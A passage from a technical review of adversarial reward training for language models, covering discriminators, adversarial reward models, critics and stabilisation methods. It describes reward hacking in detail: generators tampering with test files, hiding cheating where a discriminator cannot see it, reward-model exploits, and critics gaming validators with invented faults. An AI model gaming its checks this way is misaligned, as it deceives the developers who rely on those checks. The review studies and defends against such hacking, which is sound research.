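An equal mix of step and outcome rewards was best or tied for best on all three, though the mixed settings differed little. On AMC, the gap between 57.8% and 59.0% is one question out of 83. Step rewards alone beat outcome rewards alone in mathematics but did slightly worse in Python.

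Jin and colleagues kept the discriminator after training and used it to choose among sampled solutions. It was useful even for a generator it had not trained with. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model solved 28.6% of MATH500 with one answer per problem and 46.6% when the discriminator helped choose among 64. The best of three other step-scoring models reached 44.2%.

### Hacks that a discriminator misses

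The Countdown-Code result is strong evidence that a discriminator can stop one kind of reward hacking, but it doesn't show that discriminators prevent reward hacking in general, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. The discriminator lowers the reward for whatever is more common in the generator's output than in the references, so a hack loses its reward only if it is less common in the references and the discriminator can detect it.

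In Countdown-Code, the references themselves contained hacks, since 10% of the demonstrations tampered with the test. Let $h$ be the share of tampered answers among the generator's passing ones. The best discriminator would give

$$D(\text{tampered}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1+h}, \qquad D(\text{honest}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9+(1-h)}$$

If half of the passing answers are tampered with, a tampered answer scores 0.17 and an honest one 0.64. If only 1% are, the tampered answer scores 0.91 and the honest one 0.48, so the discriminator would reward tampering when it is rare. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, tampering and answering honestly would earn the same reward when about 21% of passing answers, or 14% of all answers, were tampered with.

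The measured rate was 1%, far lower than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that the discriminator also trained on stored earlier answers, so its examples of generated text still included the burst of tampering around step 30. The run may also have been too short for tampering to return. The rate could settle higher in a longer run or with more tampering in the demonstrations, but Damani and colleagues did not test either.

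The failure is clearer in the music study. When Wu and colleagues removed all the rule-based penalties and kept the discriminator, the generator broke the chord format, for example by continuing a chord that had never started. The output was so degenerate that they did not report harmony or diversity. Real songs contain no such sequences, so a discriminator should catch them, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why theirs didn't. Part of the reason may be how they combined the rewards. The discriminator's term, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so a sequence that the discriminator is sure is generated loses that bonus but keeps its whole coherence reward. Adding a single penalty for invalid sequences brought harmony to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1, nearly the full method's scores.

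AIRL-S has a different weak point in its store of correct solutions, which accepts any solution whose final answer passes the check. A solution that exploits the check therefore becomes a reference, and the discriminator learns to reward its steps. This probably matters little in mathematics with known answers, but it would matter in Countdown-Code, where tampered answers pass.

A discriminator also misses whatever the developer leaves out of its input. VARL's discriminator received the returned test file, so it could see tampering. If the generator had hidden its cheating in a part of the response the discriminator never sees, or had written it as ordinary-looking code, the score would not have dropped. Bou and colleagues' discriminator missed the invented preliminary results in their grant abstracts in the same way.

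The same multiplication rule also penalizes good responses that differ from the references. If a generator finds a correct repair that no human in the dataset would write, the discriminator scores it low, and the correct patch can receive little more reward than a broken one. This was intended for bug fixing, because programmers want small changes. On a task where the generator could do better than its references, a discriminator with this much influence would limit its improvement.

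## Training reward models and critics against the generator

A reward model or critic trained on labels of quality rather than authorship need not penalise a good response for differing from the references. Methods train it either to resist exploits or to find faults in the generator's responses. The labels are hard to obtain because people can't judge new responses at every update, so each method needs a less laborious way to decide which responses are bad.

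### A reward model tied to human preferences

An early version for large language models, *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), or APO, starts from the GAN objective. It replaces the discriminator with a reward model $r$ and adds two constraints:

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathrm{gold}}[r(x,y)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_r) < \eta_2, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) < \eta_1$$

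The generator $\pi$ raises the average score of its own responses, while the reward model $r$ widens the gap between their scores and those of a set of "golden" responses. A KL limit constrains $\pi$. The constraint on $r$ keeps its predicted preferences $Q_r$ close to human preferences $P$, where $P$ is the probability that people prefer one response to another and $Q_r$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the scores.

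In practice, the reward model trains on two Bradley-Terry losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{gold}}) - r(y_{\mathrm{generated}})\big) - \beta_2\log\sigma\big(r(y_{\mathrm{chosen}}) - r(y_{\mathrm{rejected}})\big)$$

The reward model can lower the first term by using any cue that separates the two authors, but it can lower the second only by predicting what annotators chose. A cue that marks authorship but not quality therefore doesn't help with the second term.

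The comparisons came from Helpful&Harmless, a dataset in which annotators chose between two responses to each prompt. The reward model trained on 20,000 prompts, for which GPT-4 wrote the golden responses. The 7-billion-parameter generators trained on another 66,000 prompts. Each round trained a new reward model and then updated the generator. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on held-out human comparisons. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

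| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Golden pairs only | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Both, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| Both, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| Both, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |

The first round, which used responses from the untrained generator, added 3.7 points, and adapting to the updated generator added another 0.8. The extra data from GPT-4 may therefore explain more of the improvement than the adversarial game does. However, the test uses a fixed set of human comparisons that doesn't cover the generator's newest responses, where updating should matter most.

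The generators improved too. A separate reward model, trained on all the human comparisons, scored one starting model at 0.99. DPO raised that score to 1.92 with the ordinary reward model and to 2.09 with the APO reward model. Two other training methods gained less from using the APO reward model. The evidence for using GPT-4's responses in adversarial training rather than in supervised fine-tuning is weaker. Fine-tuning on them reached 1.70, but DPO with the ordinary reward model reached 1.92 without them.

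The experiments provide little evidence about long runs, because only the simplest method, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, ran for three rounds. In one variant, the reward model continued from the previous round's weights instead of starting afresh. Its calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.093 over the three rounds. The generator trained against it was the best of those compared in round two, but training failed in round three.

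### Finding a reward model's exploits in advance

APO relies on the generator itself to produce bad responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a separate model, the adversarial policy, to write poor responses that a target reward model overrates. Adv-RM then adds these responses to the reward model's training data and keeps the retrained reward model frozen while the generator trains against it.

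Adv-RM decides that a response is bad by consulting a second reward model. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the adversarial policy's reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x)\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and $C$ is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. Suppose the threshold is 0. One response scores 3 on the target and 1 on the second model, and another scores 0.5 and −1.5. With $\lambda=1$, both responses get a reward of 2, although both models score the first one above 0 and differ only in how far above. With $\lambda=10$, the first gets −7 and the second 15.5, so the search moves towards responses that only the target scores above 0.

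After training, Bukharin and colleagues kept only responses whose $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary responses. About 2.5% of ordinary responses would pass this threshold if the values were normally distributed. The researchers paired each response they kept with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch on the mixture. After two rounds, the search no longer found exploits.

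The high cutoff matters because disagreement between the two models is a good sign of a bad response only when it is extreme. In a test with a simulated gold reward, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative one among the adversarial policy's responses (−0.70). The share of responses that fooled the target fell from 93% to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold.

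The exploits were crude. One leading reward model, with 27 billion parameters, gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Another, with 70 billion, overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third, with 340 billion, overrated text without punctuation. Human annotators judged the overrated response the worse of the pair in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. Llama 3.1 405B, acting as judge, agreed in only 24% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a strong language model isn't a reliable substitute for human annotators.

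Bukharin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B generators against the repaired reward models. With real preference data, a generator stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The ordinary runs peaked after only about 80 steps, so the absolute gain is modest. In the simulated setting, run with three random seeds, the best gold reward was only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model. Adv-RM mostly delays or reduces the decline after the peak and does little to raise the peak.

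Bukharin and colleagues' method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final generator worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety among the pairs. Exploits transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, so each new reward model needs its own search. The method cannot detect an exploit that both reward models overrate, and in the simulated setting the two models differed only in the order of their training data.

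### A critic whose claims are checked

*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic, which names faults instead of giving scores, against the generator. Let $R(x,y,f)$ be 1 if response $y$ meets requirement $f$ and 0 if it doesn't. A response is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, which is the same as meeting the one that it is most likely to fail. The objective is therefore

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mathrm{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\; f\sim \mathrm{critic}(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,f)\big]$$

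The critic reads the generator's response and names its most likely fault, and a separate validator checks the claim. If the critic were perfect, one such check per response would be enough. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. DPO then trains the generator to prefer responses with no confirmed fault over responses with one, and the critic to prefer confirmed claims over unconfirmed ones.

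The first test was writing biographies, of 120 people for training and 50 for evaluation. The validator checked facts against Wikipedia using FactScore, a tool that splits a text into single facts. The table shows the average number of facts per eight-sentence biography by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
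| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

Checking every fact produced slightly more correct facts than RLAC, but RLAC produced fewer wrong ones with less than a fifth of the checks. RLAC's share of correct facts fell at first, from 0.653 to 0.641, while the critic was still poor at spotting errors.

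A second experiment, with Qwen3-4B, compared an updated critic with a frozen one. Training with the updated critic raised the number of correct facts per biography from 19.6 to 21.6, while training with the frozen critic lowered it to 17.8. The frozen critic led to a higher share of correct facts, 0.825 against 0.817, because the generator wrote less.

By round 16, the validator was rejecting about 81% of the frozen critic's claims and 60% of the updated critic's. In both runs, about 18% of the facts in the final test biographies were wrong, so a critic that picked facts at random would have been right about 18% of the time. The frozen critic, right 19% of the time, had become no better than random, while the updated critic was right about 40% of the time. The comparison is rough because the verdicts come from training and the error rates from the test set.

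In RLAC's programming task, the critic writes an input that should make the program fail. The validator gets the expected output by running the same input through a reference solution, so the critic can't win by claiming that a correct output is wrong. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base's average over nine benchmark scores from 50.8 to 53.2, while reinforcement learning on fixed tests raised it to 52.3. RLAC executed 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for the fixed-test method, but it also trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, which accounts for much of the difference.

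Freezing the critic lowered the pass rate on HumanEval from 93.3% to 92.1%, a difference of two of its 164 problems. The share of each critic's tests that exposed a real error is more informative. Over three rounds, it fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the updated one. The frozen critic had begun to repeat minor variations of earlier tests.

### Reward for faults that are not there

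The critic in RLAC cannot report that a response has no errors. For biographies, its instructions require it to name exactly one error, even if the text is correct. It earns a reward whenever the validator accepts its claim, so it has an incentive to learn which false claims the validator accepts.

A critic can exploit its validator by attributing to the response a claim that the response doesn't contain. Suppose a biography correctly states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the critic reports the fault "Marie Curie was born in Paris". A validator that only looks up the claim finds it false, so the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0 for a mistake it never made. RLAC guards against this by first checking that the claim appears in the sentence the critic names.

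The critic can also point to words that are in the response but that the validator misjudges, which is harder to block. In programming, the critic might supply an input that the problem statement rules out. Two correct programs can handle such an input differently, and RLAC's validator would then record a fault.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) reimplemented RLAC on tasks where there is no encyclopedia or program to consult: judging sentiment, humour and intention in video clips, and following preferences a user gave earlier in a conversation. The generator, critic and validator all started as the same 9-billion-parameter model, and the validator stayed frozen. The critic had to quote the words it objected to instead of giving a sentence number. A program can catch an invented quotation by searching for it in the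 response, but the validator still has to judge whether the quoted words are a mistake.

That judgement was probably weak. Ong and colleagues tested the same frozen model on a related task, checking whether a clip contains evidence for one answer over another. A verdict based on one check was right 54% of the time for sentiment and 56% for humour, compared with about 50% for guessing. Combining twelve checks raised accuracy to 69% and 66%.

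Validator errors reduce the generator's advantage from answering correctly. Suppose the critic makes one claim about every response and always finds the real fault when there is one, and the validator is right with probability $q$. A correct response then receives an average reward of $q$ and a faulty one $1-q$, a difference of $2q-1$. At $q=0.95$ the difference is 0.9, but at $q=0.55$ it is 0.1. This assumes that the validator's errors are random. If they follow a pattern, the critic can learn it, and correct responses could receive less reward than faulty ones.

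The results are averages over three training runs. In the direct-judgement column, the frozen model judged the generator's answers itself, with no critic.

| Task | Before training | Direct judgement | RLAC | Ong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 55.3 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sentiment | 64.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Humour | 63.1 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 69.5 |
| User preferences | 44.7 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 75.4 |

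RLAC clearly improved on direct judgement only for user preferences, where the evidence is often explicit in the earlier conversation and a frozen model can check it by reading. On intention and sentiment, adding a trained critic made almost no difference. Ong and colleagues tested RLAC without the reliable validator it was designed to use, and as a rival to their own method. Still, their results show how much the original results depended on Wikipedia and on running code.

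Their own method doesn't train a critic. Whenever the generator produces new answers, the frozen model compares them in pairs and writes new checks, so the scoring adapts although the model doesn't learn. The score for user preferences was 46.6 with checks fixed in advance and 77.8 with checks that kept changing. For sentiment, where the generator chooses from a short list of labels, the scores were closer, at 69.4 and 71.7. Each figure comes from a single run. Evidently, a fixed scoring model can provide some of the benefit of an updated one if it is shown the generator's current answers.

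### Tests that are too easy or too hard

The generator may also learn nothing from a critic whose claims are all valid. Code-A1 (2026) trains a model that writes programs against one that writes tests. Tests that are too easy or too hard remove the learning signal, because the sampled programs then all pass or all fail and so earn the same reward.

With eight programs that each have a 50% chance of passing, the rewards differ in 99% of groups. If the chance of passing is 98%, all eight pass 85% of the time, and if it is 2%, all eight fail just as often. The test writer's natural reward is the share of programs that fail, which is highest when the test is impossible for the current generator. Purely adversarial training therefore pushes the test writer towards tests the generator can't learn from, unless the generator improves quickly enough to pass some of them.

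One remedy is to reward medium difficulty instead of failure. VisPlay, another method that Ong and colleagues reimplemented, trains a question-writing model alongside an answering model. The answering model answers each question ten times, and the question-writing model's reward is $\min(c,\,1-c)$, less a penalty for repetitive questions, where $c$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward peaks when half of the attempts agree.

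VisPlay barely improved on the starting model in the four tasks above, with changes of +0.1, +0.1, +1.9 and −2.2 points. A likely reason is that it treats the answering model's own most common answer as correct. The questions may have been at the right difficulty, but nothing corrected the model when its most common answer was wrong.

### Cooperative training on correctness labels

PRIME and TANGO train the scoring model to match the result of a check on the final answer, rather than to oppose the generator.

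PRIME's scoring model is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and a response's score is

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ so that $\sigma(r_\phi)$ predicts whether the final answer is correct. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the score $r_\phi$ splits into a reward for each token, even though the labels cover only whole responses. TANGO's verifier writes an assessment of the reasoning that ends with a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the answer check.

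Because these models are not rewarded for the generator's mistakes, training does not encourage them to invent faults or set impossible tests. It also gives them less incentive to find mistakes once those become rare. When 90% of the generator's answers are correct, a verifier that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't distinguish between answers. Developers can correct for this by giving rare labels more weight. RLAC's critic gets no reward for approving an answer, so training continues to encourage it to find the remaining errors.

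Cooperation also limits the tasks the method can be used for. PRIME and TANGO need a final answer that a program can check, as in mathematics. A biography has dozens of facts and no final answer, but a critic can still pick out one claim to look up.

### The outside source of truth

Without an outside check, either kind of pair can settle on useless behavior. A cooperative verifier and generator could both earn full reward if the verifier approved everything. An adversarial critic whose claims were always accepted would report a fault in every response, so the generator would earn zero each time and learn nothing. In both cases, neither model could increase its reward by changing only its own behavior, so further training would not fix the problem. An outside check prevents this by making at least one model's reward depend on something neither model controls.

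| Method | Outside source | How it judges new responses |
|---|---|---|
| APO | Human comparisons | It doesn't, because the comparisons are fixed in advance |
| Adv-RM | Human comparisons and a second reward model | Only through the second model's score |
| RLAC | Wikipedia or a reference program | Checks the one claim that the critic makes |
| RLAC with a frozen validator | None beyond the starting model | Checks the claim, with the starting model's errors |
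| PRIME and TANGO | Known final answers | Checks the final answer |

The most direct experimental support comes from removing the validator's verdicts or the human comparisons. When RLAC's validator returned random verdicts, the share of correct facts ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained generator's 0.619 and far below the 0.817 reached with real verdicts. This confirms that RLAC learns from the verdicts, but almost any method would fail with random labels because they contain no information, so the result doesn't show how good the validator has to be. In APO, dropping the human comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy to 56.6%, which was too poor to align a generator. This shows that authorship labels are a bad substitute for preferences, but no generator was trained against the weaker model.

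Cooper's stability in the mathematics experiment described earlier is consistent with the same explanation, because the generator couldn't influence the checker that selected Cooper's correct examples. But Cooper's frozen version never updated, so comparing the two versions can't separate the checker's effect from the effect of updating.

Ong and colleagues also ran test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that match the majority among the generator's own samples. On user preferences, training with four samples per question lowered the score by 8.2 points, and training with sixteen lowered it by 26.5. A larger sample gives a steadier majority, which lowers the score further when the majority is wrong. On sentiment, however, training with four samples lowered the score by 1.4 points and training with sixteen raised it by 4.0, so self-agreement can help where the model is usually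 right.

None of these experiments kept the task and models fixed while making the validator gradually less accurate. Such a test would show how much validator error a jointly trained pair can tolerate, and whether the critic exploits a validator that is right 90% of the time as readily as one that is right 55% of the time.

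## Methods for stabilising joint training

An external check can keep a jointly trained pair optimising for the right objective, but training can still oscillate, stall or collapse even when the labels are reliable. Developers reduce this risk by controlling how well prepared the two models are, how fast each one learns, which past responses the discriminator trains on and how abruptly the reward changes. Five methods from the earlier sections combine these controls differently.

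| Method | Warm-up | Discriminator updates per generator update | Stored responses | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | One pass over the data, for both models | 1 | None | Raw score |
| VARL | 20 steps, discriminator only | 1, skipped above 80% accuracy | Half of the generated examples | Probability times verifier |
| RAL | Before the update gate takes effect | 1, skipped above 75% or 90% running accuracy | A third, in one of five experiments | Probability, from an averaged copy in one experiment |
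| RARO | None | 1, shared with the generator | Sampled from all past answers | 0, 1 or a tie reward |
| R-AIRL | 250 steps, discriminator only | 3 | The latest 50 batches | Clipped logit |

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method and repeats the training to measure how much that part contributed. Few of the methods in the table have been tested this way, so many of the entries are based on common practice.

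### Warm-up

At the start of joint training, the generator and discriminator are usually mismatched. The generator's responses differ from the references in obvious ways, so a capable discriminator separates them immediately. A discriminator made by adding an output layer to a language model can have the opposite problem, because the new layer is untrained and its scores are close to noise. If GRPO divides by their standard deviation, these noisy scores still produce full-sized updates.

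Chi and colleagues warm up both models. The discriminator trains alone for 10 steps. Then, for one pass over the data (about 800 steps), the student fine-tunes on the teacher's replies while the discriminator learns to score those replies above the student's. They removed each half of this procedure for the 7B student. The last column averages the three other prompt sets.

| Training | LMSYS-Chat | Other prompts |
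|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| SeqKD | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the student's score on LMSYS-Chat by 1.8 points, more than GAD's lead over SeqKD, and left the student worse on other prompts than it was before any training. Chi and colleagues explain that a generator that has had a full pass of fine-tuning gets little useful feedback from a discriminator that has not been warmed up. Skipping the generator's warm-up lowered the score by 1.1 points on LMSYS-Chat but only 0.3 on the other prompts. They attribute that drop to a wide initial gap between student and teacher, which made the discriminator's task too easy.

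Damani and colleagues warm up the discriminator for only 20 steps, but their runs were short, at roughly 117 to 195 generator updates. For stories and Countdown-Code, the generator had already had supervised fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues train the discriminator alone for 250 steps and then both models for 400. Neither team tested other warm-up lengths. RARO uses no warm-up, possibly because its discriminator gives its judgement in words, and a language model can attempt such a comparison before any special training.

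### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A discriminator trained with cross-entropy has to score every reference response above a fixed threshold and every generated response below it. With the Bradley-Terry loss, it only has to score the reference response higher than the generated response to the same prompt.

Suppose that on an easy prompt the reference scores 3 and the generated response 2, and on a hard prompt they score −1 and −2. The discriminator ranks both pairs correctly by the same margin, so the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 for each. The cross-entropy loss is 2.18 for the easy prompt and 1.44 for the hard one, because the generated response to the easy prompt scores above zero and the reference for the hard prompt scores below it. To lower the cross-entropy loss, the discriminator has to learn how prompts differ from one another. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt,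 so this does not help the generator.

GAD's 3B student scored 48.9 on LMSYS-Chat with the Bradley-Terry loss and 47.9 with cross-entropy. On the other prompt sets it scored 47.9 and 46.4 respectively, and SeqKD scored 46.2, so nearly all of GAD's advantage over SeqKD disappeared there with cross-entropy. Cai and colleagues found a similar drop in RARO, where accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the discriminator judged one answer at a time instead of comparing pairs. They argue that single answers become very hard to classify as the generator nears the expert's level, so the discriminator ends up guessing and its reward becomes noise.

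Both results favour comparing responses, but cross-entropy on single responses can also work. VARL and RAL both use it, and RAL's largest discriminators matched a verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code.

### Keeping the two learners in balance

VARL and RAL use an update gate to stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the generator. VARL updates the discriminator only if its accuracy on the generator's latest batch is below 80%. Bou and colleagues use a running average of accuracy, measured on each batch before the discriminator trains on it. The limit is 90% for the multiplication task and 75% for the other tasks. After 50 skipped updates in a row (20 for multiplication), they update the discriminator anyway.

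Accuracy has a direct interpretation when a batch contains equal numbers of reference and generated responses. The highest accuracy any discriminator can reach is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho,\pi), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\rho,\pi) = \frac12\sum_y|\rho(y)-\pi(y)|$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. In the earlier example, the references are lists half the time and the generator writes lists 90% of the time. The distance is 0.4 and the best accuracy is 70%, so a gate set at 75% would normally stay open. It closes when the discriminator has found a difference of more than 0.5.

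This interpretation requires balanced batches. VARL balances them by pairing each prompt's single reference with one response drawn from the eight generated. RAL adds a reference for every generated response, including the malformed ones it leaves out. If half the responses are malformed, references make up two thirds of the batch, and a discriminator that labels everything "reference" is 67% accurate. The same threshold would then be stricter early in a run, when malformed responses are likely to be common, than later.

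While the gate is closed, the generator trains against a frozen reward model, which led to reward hacking in GAD after about 300 steps and in Cooper's comparison near step 120. RAL's limit of 50 skipped updates is well below both figures, though the number of steps a generator needs to find an exploit depends on the task and learning rate. The gate also provides some protection, because if the generator finds text that the discriminator overrates, its accuracy on current responses falls and the updates resume. Neither VARL nor RAL includes an ablation without the gate.

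R-AIRL does the opposite, updating the discriminator three times for each generator update. Fanconi and colleagues argue that a single update leaves the discriminator undertrained and its reward noisy. They did not test other ratios. Over a whole run, the discriminator gets 1,450 updates, including the warm-up, and the generator gets 400.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because their discriminators have different tasks. R-AIRL's labels depend on whether an answer agrees with the expert's, and its discriminator must judge from the reasoning whether a solution is sound. VARL's and RAL's discriminators only have to identify who wrote a response, which is often easy with long text. A gate makes sense where the discriminator would otherwise quickly outpace the generator, and extra updates make sense where it falls behind. Wu and colleagues' music study used a third option,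 a two-phase schedule for the discriminator's updates.

Size is another way to change the balance, and here the evidence conflicts. With GAD, a larger discriminator gave lower scores:

| Student | Discriminator | LMSYS-Chat | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3B | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | 7B | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 7B | 7B | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | 14B | 50.5 | 49.9 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the generator and discriminator should be evenly matched, but RAL's generators improved with discriminators up to 19 times their size. One possible reason is that GAD compares long chat replies, where a larger model can detect more signs of authorship, whereas RAL's size experiments used short answers with little style to detect. RAL also has a gate and GAD does not, so RAL's larger discriminators may have been less likely to outpace their generators. No one has tested GAD with a large discriminator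 and a gate, which would separate these explanations. The drop for the 7B student is also small enough to be noise.

RARO trains one model as both generator and discriminator, so the only way to adjust the balance between them is to change the weights on the two parts of the loss. In poetry experiments with a 1.5B model, Cai and colleagues got a validation score of 64.0 with a weight of 4/5 on the generator's part, 68.8 with 2/3 and 66.2 with 1/3. Changing the tie rewards on DeepMath moved validation accuracy only between 40.2% and 42.0%, which is within sampling error. So RARO does not need precise tuning of these settings, at least over the ranges tested.

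Developers also set learning rates by convention. RAL sets the discriminator's learning rate at 10 times the generator's for multiplication, twice the generator's for Countdown-Code and chemistry, and 1.5 times for abstracts. R-AIRL starts at twice the generator's rate, and VARL uses equal rates. None of the three papers reports results at other ratios.

### Remembering earlier responses

A discriminator trained only on the latest responses can forget how to recognise earlier ones, and the generator can then profit by returning to an old habit. A replay buffer keeps the old responses in the training data. Suppose a share $m$ of the discriminator's generated examples comes from the buffer. The best discriminator is then

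$$D^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + (1-m)\,\pi(y) + m\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the mix of responses in the buffer.

Suppose the list-writing generator has overshot and now uses lists only 10% of the time, while the references still use them half the time. Without a buffer, the best discriminator scores a list 0.83 and a paragraph 0.36, which pushes the generator strongly back towards lists and could cause another overshoot. If half of the generated examples come from a buffer of earlier outputs in which lists and paragraphs are equally common, the scores are 0.63 and 0.42, and the push towards lists is less than half as strong. The buffer damps the cycle because the discriminator responds to an average of the generator's behaviour over time.

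Old examples can also bias the generator. Suppose the buffer holds only responses from early training, 90% of which are lists. If the buffer supplies half of the examples, the rewards balance only when the generator writes lists 10% of the time. If it supplies a third, the rewards balance at 30%. In both cases, the generator is compensating for its earlier responses. This bias fades only as newer responses replace the old ones, so the rule for discarding responses matters as much as the buffer's size.

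The methods store and sample past responses differently. VARL draws equally from two buffers of responses that passed the verifier. One holds the most recent responses, and the other is a reservoir that keeps an approximately uniform sample of all of them so far. A standard way to maintain a reservoir of $K$ responses is to let the $n$-th response replace a random stored one with probability $K/n$. In the grant experiment, RAL draws 512 old responses per update from the last 500 generator batches, a window of 512,000 responses. It excludes them from the gate's accuracy measure because a discriminator that easily recognises old text could otherwise close the gate while failing on new text. R-AIRL keeps 50 batches and samples positive and negative examples in balance. RARO stores every past answer with the expert answer to the same question and mixes these pairs with new ones.

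RARO has the only ablation of the buffer. Removing the buffer reduced accuracy more than removing any of the other four parts that Cai and colleagues tested. That run ended in constant ties, with accuracy about level with plain supervised fine-tuning. RARO may need a buffer more than the other methods do because its discriminator shares weights with the generator, so the generator's updates can also overwrite what the discriminator has learned. GAD uses separate models and no buffer, and it stayed stable for its whole run.

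### Smoothing the reward

In the grant experiment, RAL keeps two copies of the discriminator. One trains as usual. The other supplies the rewards, and its weights $\bar\phi$ follow the trained weights $\phi$ slowly, a technique known as Polyak averaging:

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi + \tau\phi, \qquad \tau = 0.005$$

With a running average of the discriminator's weights, a noisy update has only a small fraction of its full effect on the reward. When the gate has skipped updates, the next one counts for more. After a gap of $k$ steps, the new weights make up $1-0.995^k$ of the average, or 22% after 50 steps.

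Averaging the discriminator's weights introduces a delay. With $\tau=0.005$, the weights in the average have a mean age of about 200 steps, so the generator may be training on rewards that the trained discriminator has already corrected. This delay can destabilise training. In the two-number game, if the discriminator's weight reaches the generator one step late, alternating updates behave exactly like simultaneous ones, and the pair spirals outwards. With penalties of weight 0.1 on both sides and steps of 0.1, the pair stays stable only up to an average delay of about two steps, although one lap takes 63 steps.

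Averaging removes sampling noise, but that game has none, so it shows the drawback of averaging without the benefit. In a real run, the delay does little harm if the generator changes little in 200 steps, and RAL's learning rates are very low. Even so, the fooling rate in the grant experiment fluctuated. Bou and colleagues did not repeat the run without averaging, so it is unclear whether averaging reduced the fluctuations or added to them.

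A developer can also limit the size of the reward. VARL and RAL use the discriminator's probability as the reward, and R-AIRL clips the discriminator's logit for each token. Fanconi and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on GSM8K with six clipping ranges. The 95% intervals are about ±2 points.

| Clipping range | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
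| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| None | 58% |

They conclude that clipping is a secondary choice. The last two rows also indicate how large the noise is. A logit of 10 corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, so clipping at ±10 should rarely change anything, yet that run finished six points below the run with no clipping. The intervals account only for the choice of test questions. The rest of the gap probably comes from chance differences between training runs, and other single-run ablations of adversarial methods may contain variation of the same size.

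The same caution applies to their test of group size. Accuracy was 53% with 4 responses per prompt, 58% with 8 and 57% with 16. Lower accuracy with 4 responses is plausible because a smaller group gives a noisier mean to compare rewards against, but the drop is no larger than the unexplained gap between the two clipping runs.

### Restraining the generator

The KL penalty limits how far each reward can move the generator from its reference model, which gives the discriminator time to adapt. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty for bug fixing and Countdown-Code, both with Qwen models. For stories they used a weight of 0.001 because they found Llama models did not train stably without it. This is an observation about one model family, not a reported ablation. GAD also uses 0.001. RAL uses 0.005 for Countdown-Code and chemistry, 0.01 for grant abstracts, 0.02 for multiplication and 0.05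 for biomedical abstracts.

These weights are not directly comparable because the rewards are on different scales. VARL omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the division makes the reward term five times larger, so a weight of 0.001 without the division restrains the generator as much as 0.005 with it. In that case, VARL's penalty on stories is about as strong as RAL's on Countdown-Code.

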